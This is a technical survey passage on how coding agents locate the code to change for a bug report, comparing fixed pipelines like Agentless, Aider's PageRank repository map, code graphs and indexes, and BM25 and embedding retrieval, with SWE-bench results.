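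Xia and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were not good enough to direct their own work. Agents had to operate special tools, and a badly designed or misused tool wasted calls. A run could last 30 or 40 turns, so it was hard for a developer to find where it went wrong. Models were also bad at noticing their own mistakes, so one wrong step, such as an inaccurate script for reproducing the bug, could mislead the agent for the rest of the run.

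A fixed pipeline is cheaper and easier to inspect. In Agentless, each stage saves its answer, the model's raw output and the token count to a file, and the next stage starts from that file. A developer can see which stage dropped the right function, correct the list by hand and rerun only the later stages. The commands are in OpenAutoCoder's *Agentless experiments on SWE-Bench*, the instructions for version 1.5.

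### From the file tree to a few lines

Django's `slugify` function turns a title into text that can be used in a web address. A user complained that it left dashes and underscores at the ends, so that `___This is a test ---` became `___this-is-a-test-`. *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) uses this issue to illustrate how a program can rewrite a bug report as a search query. The issue can also illustrate what the model sees during Agentless's narrowing steps.

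Agentless first lists the repository's folders and files as an indented tree, with no code at all. For this issue, part of the tree would look like this:

```
django/
    ...
    utils/
        ...
        text.py
        timesince.py
        timezone.py
```

The model reads the repository tree and the issue, then lists the files it rates most likely to need changes. `text.py` is an easy choice because the issue mentions `django.utils.text`. Xia and colleagues found that about half of the issues in SWE-bench Lite indicate the relevant file in some way.

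The October 2024 version of Agentless adds a second way of finding files. The model lists folders irrelevant to the issue, and an embedding model ranks the files in the remaining folders by how similar they are to the issue. Agentless merges this ranking with the files the model chose and keeps three files.

Three whole files are still a lot of text, so Agentless reduces each to a skeleton, which keeps the first line of every class and function and drops the code inside. It also keeps the fields of each class, and any comments at the level of the class or the file. A shortened skeleton of `text.py` would be:

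```
class Truncator(SimpleLazyObject):
    ...
def get_valid_filename(s):
    ...
def slugify(value, allow_unicode=False):
    ...
```

The model sees the skeletons of all three files in one prompt and picks the classes and functions worth reading. Only then does it get any working code. `slugify` has about 15 lines, or roughly 150 tokens, and the fault is in the last two:

```
value = re.sub(r'[^\w\s-]', '', value.lower()).strip()
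return re.sub(r'[-\s]+', '-', value)
```

In the last localization step of Agentless, the model lists the places to edit as line numbers, functions or classes. Agentless runs this step four times at a high temperature, so the four lists may differ.

Most issues leave more code than this one. These are the averages over the 300 issues of SWE-bench Lite for the October version, with tokens estimated at ten per line:

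| After choosing | Lines left | Tokens left, roughly | Issues where the right location is still included | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 3,424 | 34,000 | 81.7% | $0.06 |
| Classes and functions | 698 | 7,000 | 58.3% | $0.02 |
| Edit locations, per list | about 180 | 1,800 | about 49% | $0.07 for all four |

After three questions to the model, less than a thousandth of the average SWE-bench codebase remains, but any single list of locations misses the right one for about half of the issues. The right location is most often lost when the model chooses functions from their skeletons.

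### Writing and choosing a patch

For each of the four lists, Agentless prompts the model with the chosen code, plus ten extra lines on either side, to generate ten patches. The model writes each patch as a piece of existing code and its replacement. This produces forty candidate patches per issue, and Agentless submits one of them.

Agentless first runs regression tests, which are the repository's existing tests that passed before the change. The model removes any tests it predicts should not apply, and Agentless keeps the patches that break the fewest of the remaining tests.

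Existing tests rarely cover the reported bug, so the model also writes 40 candidate reproduction tests from the issue. Agentless runs them on the unrepaired code, discards those that don't reproduce the bug, and selects one of the rest by majority vote. After a good patch is applied, the test's output should show that the bug is gone.

In the last step, Agentless takes a vote among the remaining patches, ignoring differences in spacing and comments, and submits the most common one. This assumes that a model is more likely to repeat a correct fix than a wrong one. That may not hold when an issue is misleading, and Xia and colleagues found that 5% of SWE-bench Lite issues suggest a solution that differs from the developers' fix.

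### Results on SWE-bench Lite

Xia and colleagues published two main sets of results, both with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| | July 2024 version | October 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 82 of 300 (27.3%) | 96 of 300 (32.0%) |
| Cost per issue | $0.34 | $0.70 |
| Tokens per issue | 42,376 | 78,166 |
| Patch edits the right file | 68.7% | 69.7% |
| Patch edits the right function | 51.0% | 52.0% |
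| Patch edits the right lines | 34.3% | 35.3% |

Each version had the highest resolve rate of any open-source system at the time, though several commercial agents did better, the best of them scoring 43.0% when the October version came out. OpenAI also used Agentless to report its o1 models' SWE-bench scores. OpenAutoCoder's *Agentless* (2024), the project's main page, reports that Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 40.7% on Lite and 50.8% on SWE-bench Verified in December 2024.

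In the location figures, a patch counts as correct if it edits every place the developers edited. These figures describe the one patch Agentless submitted, whereas the percentages in the narrowing table describe the code still in the model's context. A patch can fix a bug by editing different places, so the location figures understate how often Agentless found a workable place for the fix.

The October version found the right code only one point more accurately at each level than the July version, but it resolved 14 more issues, so most of the improvement seems to come from better patch selection. With voting alone, the October version resolved 77 issues. Adding regression tests raised this to 81, about the same as the July version, and adding reproduction tests raised it to 96. The new ways of finding code may still have helped by producing more varied patches, but they brought no visible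 gain without the reproduction tests.

Finding the code cost about $0.15 per issue, writing the patches cost $0.29, and most of the remaining money went to generating reproduction tests.

### What each narrowing step adds

Xia and colleagues also changed the localization steps one at a time. GPT-4o identified the right file for 78.7% of issues when choosing from the file tree, while embedding retrieval found it for 67.7%. Together they found it for 81.7%. Adding retrieval therefore gained about nine issues out of 300, a modest but useful improvement because no later step could have recovered those files.

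Skeletons did better than complete files, even though they contain less information. When the model chose functions from the full text of the three files, it kept the right location for 53.7% of issues at a cost of $0.15, compared with 58.3% at $0.02 when it used skeletons. Xia and colleagues think the long prompts confused GPT-4o. As with Claude 2's longer prompts on SWE-bench, the effect may be smaller with current models, but skeletons would still save tokens.

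Skipping the function step had a similar effect. When the model went straight from whole files to edit locations, it kept the right place for 47.0% of issues, at a cost of $0.18. With the function step in between, it kept the right place for 50.7%, and the two steps together cost $0.08. The difference in accuracy is 11 issues in a single run, so the main reason to include the function step is that it lowers the cost.

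The results for repeated sampling are harder to read. These are the three ways Xia and colleagues tried of turning the last localization answer into 40 patches:

| Lists of edit locations | Right location included | Lines shown for each patch | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One list, the model's most likely answer | 50.7% | 189 | 88 |
| Four lists merged into one | 56.3% | 342 | 85 |
| Four lists used separately | about 49% each | about 180 | 96 |

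Merging the lists found more of the right code but did not resolve more issues. Keeping them separate gave the best result, probably because together the lists still cover the same places while each prompt stays short. The July version had merged the four lists into two pairs and written 21 patches for each pair.

A gap of eight or eleven issues is not large, and SWE-agent's total changed by four issues between identical runs on the same benchmark. But other evidence shows that finding the location was not enough. The merged list included the right location for 169 issues, while at least one of the 40 patches was correct for only 126. So for at least 43 issues, Agentless located the code but never wrote a working fix. For another 30, it wrote a correct patch but submitted a different one.

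### When an early step misses

The main objection to this design is that it can't correct its localization errors. If the right file is not among the three that Agentless keeps, the model never receives its skeleton and can only choose among wrong functions in the later steps. An agent in the same position can run another search. Xia and colleagues criticized agents for letting one wrong step spoil the rest of a run, but their pipeline has a version of the same problem, although its errors are fewer and easier to trace.

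Al Mamun and Uddin found a clear example in Django. `FilePathField` lets a user choose a file from a folder, and the issue was a request to let the folder's path be a function, so that Django could work out the location at run time. Agentless selected `serializer.py` and similar files and patched the code that saves such values for database migrations, but the fix belonged in an `__init__.py` file. When Al Mamun and Uddin gave Agentless that file, it produced a patch that addressed the cause.

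This mistake is understandable because in the first step the model has only the names of files and folders, plus whatever it learned about the project in training. Python projects contain many files named `__init__.py`, and the name doesn't indicate what is in them. Al Mamun and Uddin report that replacing Agentless's file selection with their own method increased its resolved issues by over 20%.

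Sampling does little to prevent this kind of miss, because Agentless samples only at the last localization step, after it has selected the three files. The embedding search is its only safeguard at the file stage. Keeping more files would also help, but the model would have to read more skeletons and code.

SWE-bench Lite also makes the file stage look easier than it often is. The developers' fix for every Lite issue changes a single file, so only one of the three selected files has to be correct. Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* that 14% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified and 86% of the public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro need changes to more than one file.

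Fattha and colleagues ran Agentless's file localization stage on 105 issues from three Python projects, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It used only about 4,000 tokens per issue and listed all the needed files for 28 issues, compared with about 51 when the same model explored freely. Of the 83 issues that needed several files, Agentless listed all of them for 12.

Some of those failures come from settings a developer could change. The file stage returned at most five files and considered only Python files, but 18% of the needed files were of other types, mostly documentation. A larger model would probably also do better. But choosing several files at once from a list of names is harder than choosing one, because the model cannot open the first file and see what it imports.

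Agentless also has trouble with vague issues. Xia and colleagues removed the SWE-bench Lite issues with poor or misleading descriptions and sorted the rest by how much they reveal about where the code needs to change. Agentless did about as well as the commercial agents when the issue named a location, contained an error trace or included good keywords. The commercial agents did better when the issue gave no clue, which Xia and colleagues attribute to the agents' search tools.

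### Fixed pipelines with newer models

With better models, the same prompts find more of the relevant code. *CuraLoc* (Warrier, Sankaran and White, 2026) reran Agentless's localization on 454 Verified tasks and checked whether its first ten answers included every file and function that the developers had changed. With GPT-5.2, they included all the files for 81.9% of tasks and all the functions for 63.1%. With GPT-6 Astra, they did so for 90.3% and 79.7%, using about 28,000 tokens per task. The pipeline therefore drops far fewer of the correct locations than it did with GPT-4o, although it still misses at least one changed file in about one task in ten.

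Warrier and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, also built a new pipeline, CuraLoc, that keeps a fixed schedule but gives the model more say in what it reads. The model makes three decisions:

1. It lists files from three points of view: which component defines the behaviour, which code runs when the failure occurs, and where a correction belongs. CuraLoc ranks the files by how many of these lists they appear on and keeps up to 15.
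2. It reads short descriptions of the classes and functions in the top files. Besides the signature, each description has a summary of what the code does, from the code's own documentation or from a smaller model. The model picks starting points and chooses for each one what else to fetch: its callers, the functions it calls, other methods of its class, or other versions of the same method in related classes.
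3. CuraLoc fetches that code without consulting the model again, and the model ranks up to ten places to edit.

The second step addresses a weakness of skeletons, which show a function's name but not what it does or what it is connected to. With GPT-5.2, CuraLoc's first ten answers included all the needed functions for 79.6% of the Verified tasks, 16.5 points more than Agentless. With GPT-6 Astra, the lead shrank to 9.5 points (89.2% against 79.7%), and CuraLoc used about five times as many tokens as Agentless. Warrier and colleagues did not test whether the better locations led to more repairs.

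One experiment tested how far the model can get without reading any code. On Lite, the function it ranked first from the descriptions alone was the complete answer for 55.8% of tasks. This rose to 67.2% after one more call in which it read the code. The summaries mattered less, as removing them lowered the score by only 2.6 points. It therefore seems that the model can choose what to read from short descriptions but needs to see the code before deciding what to change.

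CuraLoc has a more careful design but still misses needed functions early. In 93.9% of the cases where its ten answers lacked a needed function, at least one of the missing functions had never reached the final step. When all the needed functions reached that step, the model listed them in 98.4% of runs.

Fixed questions are also useful for training, because every merged pull request contains the correct answers. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) describes training small language models on such questions. In one, the model receives an issue and the file tree and must name the files the developers changed. In another, it receives the issue and a skeleton of function names and must name the changed functions. Training an agent to explore freely is harder, since a pull request records which code the developers changed but not how they searched for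 it.

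## Repository maps, symbol indexes and code graphs

Agentless can shrink a file to a skeleton because code has a structure that an ordinary program can extract. Files contain classes, classes contain methods, and a function may call another function in a different folder. `grep` treats code as lines of text. It can list every line that contains `save`, but if a project has several functions with that name, it can't show which one a particular line calls.

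Repository maps, symbol indexes and code graphs are meant to work out the relationships between parts of a codebase, so that the model doesn't have to rediscover them by searching. Lin and colleagues give the example of a timeout in a configuration file that affects a database connection, a load balancer and a safety cut-off, each in a different module. An engineer would trace the setting to every place that uses it. The faulty line this leads to may share no words with the bug report.

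### Aider's repository map

Aider is an open-source coding assistant that runs in a terminal. Aider's *Building a better repository map with tree sitter* (2023) argues that GPT-4 was already good at changing code once it was told which files to change and how they fitted into the project. Suppose a developer wants a class to use the project's own logging system instead of print statements. The model needs the full text of the class but only the names and arguments of the logging functions, so sending the whole logging file would waste space in the prompt.

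Aider sends the model a map of the repository with each request. The map lists files, with the lines that define the most important classes and functions in each. In 2023 the developer still had to choose which files to edit, and the map provided only background. The model could also request a file listed in the map.

Aider builds the map with tree-sitter, a parser that turns source code into a syntax tree and supports dozens of languages. It searches the tree for definitions, such as a function's name where the function is written, and references, such as the same name where other code calls the function.

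Take a project with three files. `main.py` calls `login` and `logout`, which `auth.py` defines, and `clean`, which `utils.py` defines. `auth.py` also calls `clean`. The map would look roughly like this:

```
auth.py:
⋮
│def login(name, password):
⋮
│def logout(session):

utils.py:
⋮
│def clean(text):
```

In a large project even these lines would overflow the prompt, so Aider has to choose among them. It builds a graph in which each file is a node and each reference is a link from the file that uses a name to the file that defines it. Docs.rs' *repo-mapper 0.0.1*, a specification that an outside developer reconstructed from Aider's source code, gives the weight of a link. It is the square root of the number of times the file uses the name, multiplied by any of these factors that apply:

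- 10 if the chat mentions the name
- 10 if the name has at least eight characters and looks like several words joined together, such as `technical_404_response`
- 0.1 if the name starts with an underscore, which in Python marks internal code
- 0.1 if more than five files define the name

A file that calls `technical_404_response` four times therefore gets a link of weight 20. If dozens of files in a project define a `get`, a file that calls `get` a hundred times has a link of weight 1 to each of them. OpenOxide's *Repo Mapping* lists `new`, `index` and `id` as other frequent names that are of little use for judging relevance.

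Aider matches names by spelling alone, so a call to `get` links to every file that defines a `get`, even if the call never runs that definition.

### Ranking the files

Aider ranks the files with PageRank, which began as a way to rank web pages. Imagine a reader who follows links at random and sometimes jumps to a new page instead. A page's rank is the share of time the reader spends on it. For Aider, a file ranks highly if many files refer to it, especially if those files rank highly themselves. The rank of a file f is:

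```
rank(f) = (1 − d) × p(f)
          + d × [ sum over g of rank(g) × w(g,f) / W(g)  +  D × p(f) ]
```

The sum covers every file g that refers to f. w(g,f) is the weight of g's links to f, and W(g) is the total weight of g's links. The reader follows a link with probability d. Aider's ranking uses NetworkX's *pagerank* function, which sets d to 0.85 by default. When the reader jumps, the probability of landing on f is p(f). D is the combined rank of all files that have no outgoing references.

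In the example, `main.py` makes two references to `auth.py` and one to `utils.py`. The names are short and each call occurs once, so every link has a weight of 1. NetworkX adds up parallel links, for a total weight of 2 from `main.py` to `auth.py` and 1 from `main.py` to `utils.py`. Two calls to `login` alone would have given a weight of only 1.41, because of the square root. `main.py` passes two thirds of its rank to `auth.py` and one third to `utils.py`, while `auth.py` passes all of its rank to `utils.py`.

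`utils.py` has no outgoing references, so a reader who arrives there has no link to follow and must jump. PageRank shares out the rank of such a file in the same proportions as any other jump. If the developer has not yet opened a file, each of the three has a probability of one third:

```
main  = 0.05 + 0.85 × (utils/3)
auth  = 0.05 + 0.85 × (2/3 × main + utils/3)
utils = 0.05 + 0.85 × (1/3 × main + auth + utils/3)
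```

The solution is 0.193 for `main.py`, 0.302 for `auth.py` and 0.505 for `utils.py`.

Aider uses the personalized form of PageRank, in which jumps favour some files over others. It favours files that the developer has added to the chat or mentioned, and files whose path contains a name from the chat. All other files get a jump probability of zero. The rank of a file without outgoing references then goes only to the favoured files. This changes the results considerably:

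| File | No file in the chat | `main.py` in the chat | `auth.py` in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main.py` | 0.193 | 0.429 | 0 |
| `auth.py` | 0.302 | 0.243 | 0.541 |
| `utils.py` | 0.505 | 0.328 | 0.459 |

With `auth.py` in the chat, `main.py` drops to zero because no reference leads back to it. The ranking therefore places code that the open file uses above code that uses the open file. This won't help a developer who is about to change `login` and needs to know that `main.py` calls it.

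Two of Aider's adjustments have odd effects. It multiplies the weight of every reference from a file in the chat by 50, but PageRank uses only the relative weights of a file's outgoing links, so the factor mostly cancels out. To keep files with only definitions in the ranking, Aider also gives a file a weak link to itself for each definition that no file refers to. If `utils.py` contained one unused function, its only outgoing link would be to itself, and the imagined reader would keep following it. With no file in the chat, the rank of `utils.py` would rise from 0.505 to 0.872, and an effect this large is probably unintended.

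### Fitting the map into the prompt

Aider searches for the largest number of top-ranked definitions that fits the token budget. According to Aider's *Repository map*, the default budget is about 1,000 tokens, and Aider can expand it considerably when the chat contains no files. The default budget holds about 100 lines, so most files in an average repository would not appear.

The choice of what to include therefore matters a lot, and frequently used names aren't always relevant. The ミツモア Tech blog (2024) reports that its company's map consisted mostly of methods for feature flags, which switch parts of a product on and off, and of very general names such as `name()`. Aider gives less weight to names with many definitions, which should help with `name()` but wouldn't help with a feature-flag method that one file defines and hundreds of files call.

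Neither of Aider's two accounts of the map compares results with and without it. *Code Isn't Memory* (Bhola, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) left Aider out of its comparison of coding agents because Aider rebuilds the whole prompt, including the map, on every turn, so the model provider can't reuse its processing from earlier turns.

### Looking up a symbol

A repository map shows the model a selection of names at the start, whereas a symbol index lets it look up specific names as it works. AutoCodeRover, which Yuntong Zhang and colleagues built in 2024, gives the model commands such as `search_class`, `search_method` and `search_method_in_class`. These commands search the syntax tree, so they return definitions and leave out comments and other text containing the same word.

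In the earlier Matplotlib case, an agent with AutoCodeRover's commands could have requested the method `__init__` in the class `Grid` directly, instead of searching through 47 matches. The agent still has to know or guess the name. If the project has tests that trigger the bug, AutoCodeRover can compare which code runs in failing and passing tests, and this comparison can suggest names to look up.

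Language servers also try to work out which definition each use of a name refers to. Code editors use them for two common operations. "Go to definition" takes a position in a file, such as a call to `save` on line 40, and returns the place where that particular `save` is defined. "Find references" lists the places that use a given definition. A developer who wants to change `login` can use "find references" to locate `main.py`, the file that Aider's ranking dropped.

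An agent must find one occurrence of the name before it can use either operation, so language servers supplement text search rather than replace it. The agent must also choose to use the language server, and Lin and colleagues' agent mostly ignored a similar tool.

### Searching a graph of the code

LocAgent (2025) gives the model a graph of the whole repository. The nodes are folders, files, classes and functions. There are four types of edges:

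- contains, from a folder to its files, or from a class to its methods
- imports, from a file to the code it loads
- invokes, from a function to the functions it calls
- inherits, from a class to the class it extends

The agent has three tools. `SearchEntity` finds nodes that match a keyword, `TraverseGraph` follows edges of selected types for a set number of steps, and `RetrieveEntity` returns a node's code. In the Django case, an agent could find `technical_404_response` and then follow "invokes" edges backwards to `response_for_exception`, which calls it from another file. One more step would return the callers of `response_for_exception`, even if they don't contain the string `technical_404`.

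CoSIL, also from 2025, has a model search a code graph in repeated steps. OrcaLoca divides the search among specialised sub-agents. *SWE-Adept* (He and Roy, 2026) counts OrcaLoca as a graph system, but *LARGER* (Hu, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists it among agents that search through the shell.

### Graph agents against text-search agents

Hu and colleagues compared ten systems on LocBench (560 Python issues) and MuLocBench (1,100 issues that usually need changes to several files). Each score is the percentage of issues for which a system's top five files included every file that needed changing. Claude Code ran with Claude Opus 4.6, and the other agents and pipelines used GPT-5.2.

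| System | How it searches | LocBench | MuLocBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword ranking, no language model | 49.3% | 24.5% |
| Agentless | Fixed pipeline | 68.9% | 28.9% |
| LocAgent | Graph tools | 65.3% | 25.7% |
| CoSIL | Graph search | 68.2% | 27.0% |
| SWE-agent | Search commands | 70.9% | 31.3% |
| OpenHands | Shell | 67.5% | 43.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | Shell | 70.7% | 46.6% |
| Codex | Shell | 74.1% | 50.0% |
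| Claude Code | Text search | 75.2% | 54.9% |
| LARGER | Text search with graph results added | 87.0% | 55.7% |

LocAgent and CoSIL did worse than every text-search agent, except that CoSIL narrowly beat OpenHands on LocBench. On MuLocBench, both were more than 20 points behind Codex. The results are especially poor for LocAgent, since its developers created LocBench.

LARGER, Hu and colleagues' own system, also uses a graph but gives the agent no graph tools. The agent runs an ordinary text search, and LARGER finds the graph nodes that correspond to the matching lines. For each match, it adds up to ten related items to the search output, leaving out low-confidence links. These items can include callers, parent classes, tests and documentation, even if they contain none of the search terms.

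When Hu and colleagues removed the added graph results, LARGER's MuLocBench score fell from 55.7% to 48.2%. Removing all of its graph features lowered the score to 46.8%, about nine points below the full agent and almost the same as mini-swe-agent's. LARGER also used fewer tokens than Codex on these issues (353,000 against 522,000) and less time per issue (100 seconds against 140).

The benefit was smaller on other kinds of tasks. On SWE-Atlas, LARGER wrote acceptable tests for 34 of 90 tasks (37.8%) and Codex for 29 (32.2%). On 124 questions about codebases, LARGER was ahead of Codex by three questions.

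Hu and colleagues conclude that graph evidence helps only when it appears in the agent's usual text search results. Their results fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because LocAgent and CoSIL differ from LARGER in their prompts and graphs as well as in how the model gets the results. A direct test would give the same agent the same graph, once through separate tools and once within the search output.

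However, He and Roy also report results in which the graph systems LocAgent and OrcaLoca beat SWE-agent. On SWE-bench Lite with GPT-5.2, LocAgent's top five functions included all the needed ones for 64.6% of tasks, compared with 64.2% for OrcaLoca and 60.0% for SWE-agent. The graph systems also did better with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and on 200 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of text-search agent. Lin and colleagues' earlier comparison used the same measure and the same Lite tasks, with a slightly older OpenAI model. LocAgent's score was similar, but the text-search agent was Codex, which beat it by almost 24 points. LocAgent therefore compares well with SWE-agent but not with Codex. The choice of agent doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since LocAgent trailed even SWE-agent in Hu and colleagues' test. Still, a graph tool that beats SWE-agent may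 not beat the text search that developers use today.

Better localization also didn't always lead to more repairs. In tests by He and Roy using GPT-5.2, SWE-agent with RepoGraph's code graph located the relevant functions slightly more often than plain SWE-agent but resolved fewer SWE-bench Lite issues (50.3% versus 52.5%).

### Writing the structure into the code

Lin and colleagues' method, CodeAnchor, is even simpler than LARGER's. A program analyses the repository in advance and writes what it finds into the source files as comments. For the Django function, the comment would look something like this:

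```
# function technical_404_response
# used by: response_for_exception
def technical_404_response(request, exception):
```

The agent needs no new tool or instructions. It searches with `grep` as usual, and the comments appear in the results or next to the code it opens. Lin and colleagues call the comments "deterministic anchors" because they stay the same from run to run while the model's choices vary.

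The comments raised Codex's success rate by 2.2 points on Lite, as the section on shell search described, and from 61.9% to 63.1% on SWE-bench Verified. The agent made about 1.5 fewer tool calls per task and read 9% to 10% more tokens. It was slightly less likely to rank the right file first, partly because it sometimes followed a comment to a neighbouring function before reaching the faulty one.

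The main benefit was consistency. In the repeated runs on 50 Lite tasks, the average success rate rose from 74.0% to 77.2%, and the variation between runs fell by roughly half. But the share of tasks solved at least once in ten runs was 90% with or without the comments. The comments apparently helped the agent find a good approach more often, but didn't enable it to solve more of the tasks.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the better locations led to better repairs. For the 80 Verified tasks on which the agent had named different functions with and without comments, they gave each set of functions to the same repair agent. It fixed 48 tasks with the functions found using comments and 38 with those found without them, a gain of about two percentage points over all 500 tasks.

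Adding links for configuration settings and data flow to the comments left the Lite score unchanged and raised token use from 446,000 to 530,000 per task. In large projects, some helper functions have so many connections that their names fill the comments and crowd the search results. Keeping only the "used by" links worked about as well on Verified, where such helpers are common, but on Lite it lowered the success rate by 3 points and raised tool calls from 34 to 55.

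In *LLM Agents Can See Code Repositories*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew the graph as a picture for models that can read images. Replacing the text output of shell commands with pictures lowered the resolve rate on Verified by 14 to 34 points, depending on the model. Adding pictures to the ordinary text changed the resolve rate little but often saved money. GPT-5-mini went from 55.0% to 55.4% at 26% lower cost, while GPT-5.1 fell from 51.0% to 48.8% at 46% lower cost.

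### Turning an index on and off

Bhola and colleagues at SuperAGI tested an index inside SuperCoder, the company's agent. SuperCoder has one tool for searching the index and another for listing a function's callers and the functions it calls. They ran SuperCoder with and without these two tools on 91 tasks in Go, Java and Python, three times each, and compared it with OpenCode, an open-source agent that relies on ripgrep. All three set-ups used Claude Opus 4.7.

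| | SuperCoder with index | SuperCoder without index | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 50.4% | 41.9% | 45.3% |
| At least one needed file among the first five | 84.5% | 44.3% | 75.3% |
| Share of needed files among the first five | 61.1% | 33.0% | 60.1% |
| Turns per task | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Cost per resolved issue | $2.30 | $2.84 | $2.92 |

Adding the index to SuperCoder raised its resolve rate by 8.5 points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But SuperCoder searched poorly without the index. OpenCode, with the same model and no index, reached a needed file far more often than SuperCoder did without one. The test may therefore overstate the benefit of the index, as may the tests of SWE-agent's editor and CODESTRUCT's `readCode`.

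The comparison with OpenCode is closer to the choice a developer faces, and there the difference in resolve rate could be due to chance (p = 0.087). The two agents also found almost the same share of the needed files. The index's clearest advantage over text search was that the agent using it took about eight fewer turns.

The index combines a call graph with keyword ranking and embeddings, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the call graph. Bhola and colleagues suggest that an index is most useful for changes that span several files. The gain in finding files was indeed largest on tasks that needed three or more, but the gain in resolved issues was about 6 points on those tasks, compared with about 11 points on single-file tasks. These groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

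### Following a chain of calls

A code graph is most useful when the bug is several calls away from anything the issue mentions. SWE-Adept, by He and Roy, is built for such cases. Its agent starts from a name in the issue, sees a short preview of that code with a list of the functions that code calls, and picks one to follow. It follows one path until it has learned enough or decides the path is irrelevant, then tries another. It reads complete functions only at the end, when it ranks the candidates.

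SWE-Adept found all the needed functions for 70.8% of Lite tasks with GPT-5.2, about 6 points more than LocAgent. It used 197,000 tokens per task, slightly fewer than LocAgent but two and a half times as many as SWE-agent. It was more accurate when the agent followed calls for a few steps than when it followed none. Accuracy fell again on the deepest searches, a drop that He and Roy attribute to harder tasks. The agent chose how deep to go, so following calls may not have caused the higher accuracy. But SWE-Adept's lead over OrcaLoca also grew with depth, as one would expect if its way of following calls helps.

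SWE-bench may understate how much a code graph helps. Lin and colleagues note that most bugs in SWE-bench Lite and Verified are only one or two steps from where a search begins. They expect graphs to help more with bugs that are further away, but they did not test any.

### Choosing the right function in a file

Structure can also help after the agent has opened the right file. *RepoNav* (Chai, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined cases in which an agent named the wrong function. In 44% to 58% of these cases, depending on the model, the wrong function was in the correct file. The agent often settled on a prominent function, such as one that users call directly, without checking the others beside it.

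In one case from GitPython, a library for controlling Git, a search returned mostly small helper functions and the agent missed the method that needed fixing, `Git.execute`. A list of the file's classes and functions would have shown it, so Chai and colleagues added a command, `list_symbols`, that returns this list with line numbers. Their full system, RepoNav, also groups search results by file and shows a few neighbouring functions that may be useful for comparison.

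They tested four versions of mini-swe-agent on LocBench. These are averages over seven models, and an answer counts as correct only if the top five predictions include everything that needed changing:

| Tools | Right files | Right functions |
|---|---|---|
| Shell only | 73.3% | 44.1% |
| Shell and embedding search | 75.3% | 48.4% |
| The same, with `list_symbols` | 75.5% | 50.9% |
| RepoNav | 77.4% | 55.7% |

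RepoNav helped models choose the right function much more than it helped them choose the right file. The strongest model in the test, Gemini 3 Flash, gained nothing from embedding search alone, but with RepoNav its score for choosing functions rose from 62.5% to 68.9%. This is fairly good evidence that the gain isn't limited to weak models.

The layout of the search results mattered as well as the information in them. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, putting a lot of file structure directly into the results gave a function score of 47.0%. RepoNav's short outline gave 52.1% and used fewer tokens, because the agent requested the full list of a file's functions only when it needed one. RepoNav still used about twice as many tokens per issue as plain embedding search (62,400 against 31,700). Chai and colleagues did not test whether RepoNav led to more repairs.

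RepoNav parses only the five highest-ranked files after each search, so it doesn't need a graph of the whole repository. Parsing usually takes less than a second.

### What an index costs

Building an index is usually quick. SWE-Adept builds its index in less than a minute per repository. Lin and colleagues analysed pytest (73,000 lines) in 7 seconds and Django (367,000 lines) in 133 seconds. Django took almost twenty times as long with only five times as many lines, so analysis time can grow much faster than code size. This matters little if an agent works on the same project for weeks, but more if it must analyse a new repository for every task.

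Dynamic languages such as Python are harder to analyze because a program can choose which function to call, or replace one function with another, while it is running. A tool that only reads the code may not be able to tell when this happens. Lin and colleagues record only the links they can verify, so their comments are incomplete. They found that fewer than 3% of the functions that needed fixing explicitly used such features. Their agent could also fall back on text search when a link was missing, whereas an agent that relied entirely on a graph would have more trouble.

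In Bhola and colleagues' test, the index raised the resolve rate by 17 percentage points in Go, 7 in Java and 2 in Python. This pattern would make sense if indexes work better for languages that declare their types, but each language had only 20 to 35 tasks.

An index must also keep up with code edits, and most of these systems update only what has changed. Aider re-parses a file when its modification time differs from the stored one. LARGER re-parses the files that changed since the last commit, and SuperCoder marks search results that may be stale. These updates have had little testing. Lin and colleagues' agent could not edit code during the localization runs, and Bhola and colleagues started every task with a fresh copy of the repository and a new index.

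## Embedding retrieval and how it compares with text search

To use text search, a symbol index or a code graph, an agent needs a name or phrase to start from. Embedding retrieval, which companies that offer it usually call semantic search, can also work from a description of what the code does. It ranks passages of code by how close they are in meaning to a query such as "where do we handle authentication?". Researchers usually compare it with BM25, which ranks files by the words they share with the query.

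### Ranking by shared words

Unlike `grep`, BM25 gives each file a score, so a program can take the top few. A file gets more credit for a word that few other files contain. It also gets more credit for containing the word several times, though each repetition adds less than the one before. Long files get less credit per match, because they are likely to contain any given word by chance. A common version of the formula is:

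```
score(D,Q) = sum over words q in Q of
             IDF(q) × f(q,D) × (k + 1)
             / [ f(q,D) + k × (1 − b + b × |D|/L) ]

IDF(q) = ln( 1 + (N − n(q) + 0.5) / (n(q) + 0.5) )
```

Q is the query and D is a file. The word q occurs f(q,D) times in the file, |D| is the file's length, and L is the average file length. The project has N files, and n(q) of them contain q. Developers choose k and b, often setting k around 1.5 and b around 0.75.

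Suppose a project has 1,000 files, and a query contains `reset_index`, which occurs in 5 files, and "does", which occurs in 600. The IDF is 5.2 for `reset_index` and 0.5 for "does", so a match on the rare name counts about ten times as much. In a file of average length, BM25 multiplies the IDF by 1 for one occurrence, by 2.2 for ten, and never by more than 2.5. In a file four times as long, it multiplies the IDF by 0.43 for one occurrence.

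BM25 needs no trained model and takes little computation. Like `grep`, though, it can't match a query to code that uses different words.

### Ranking by meaning

An embedding model, or encoder, turns each piece of text into a list of numbers. Training brings the lists for related texts closer together, so a question about logging in can end up near a function called `authenticate`.

Most files are too long for an encoder to represent well as a whole, so developers cut them into chunks. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, used chunks of 500 tokens, with an overlap of 50 tokens between neighbours. An embedding model converted each chunk into 1,536 numbers, which they stored in a database. For each search, the same model converted the query, and the database returned the ten chunks with the highest cosine similarity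 to it:

```
similarity(a,b) = (a1×b1 + a2×b2 + ... + an×bn)
                  / (length of a × length of b)
```

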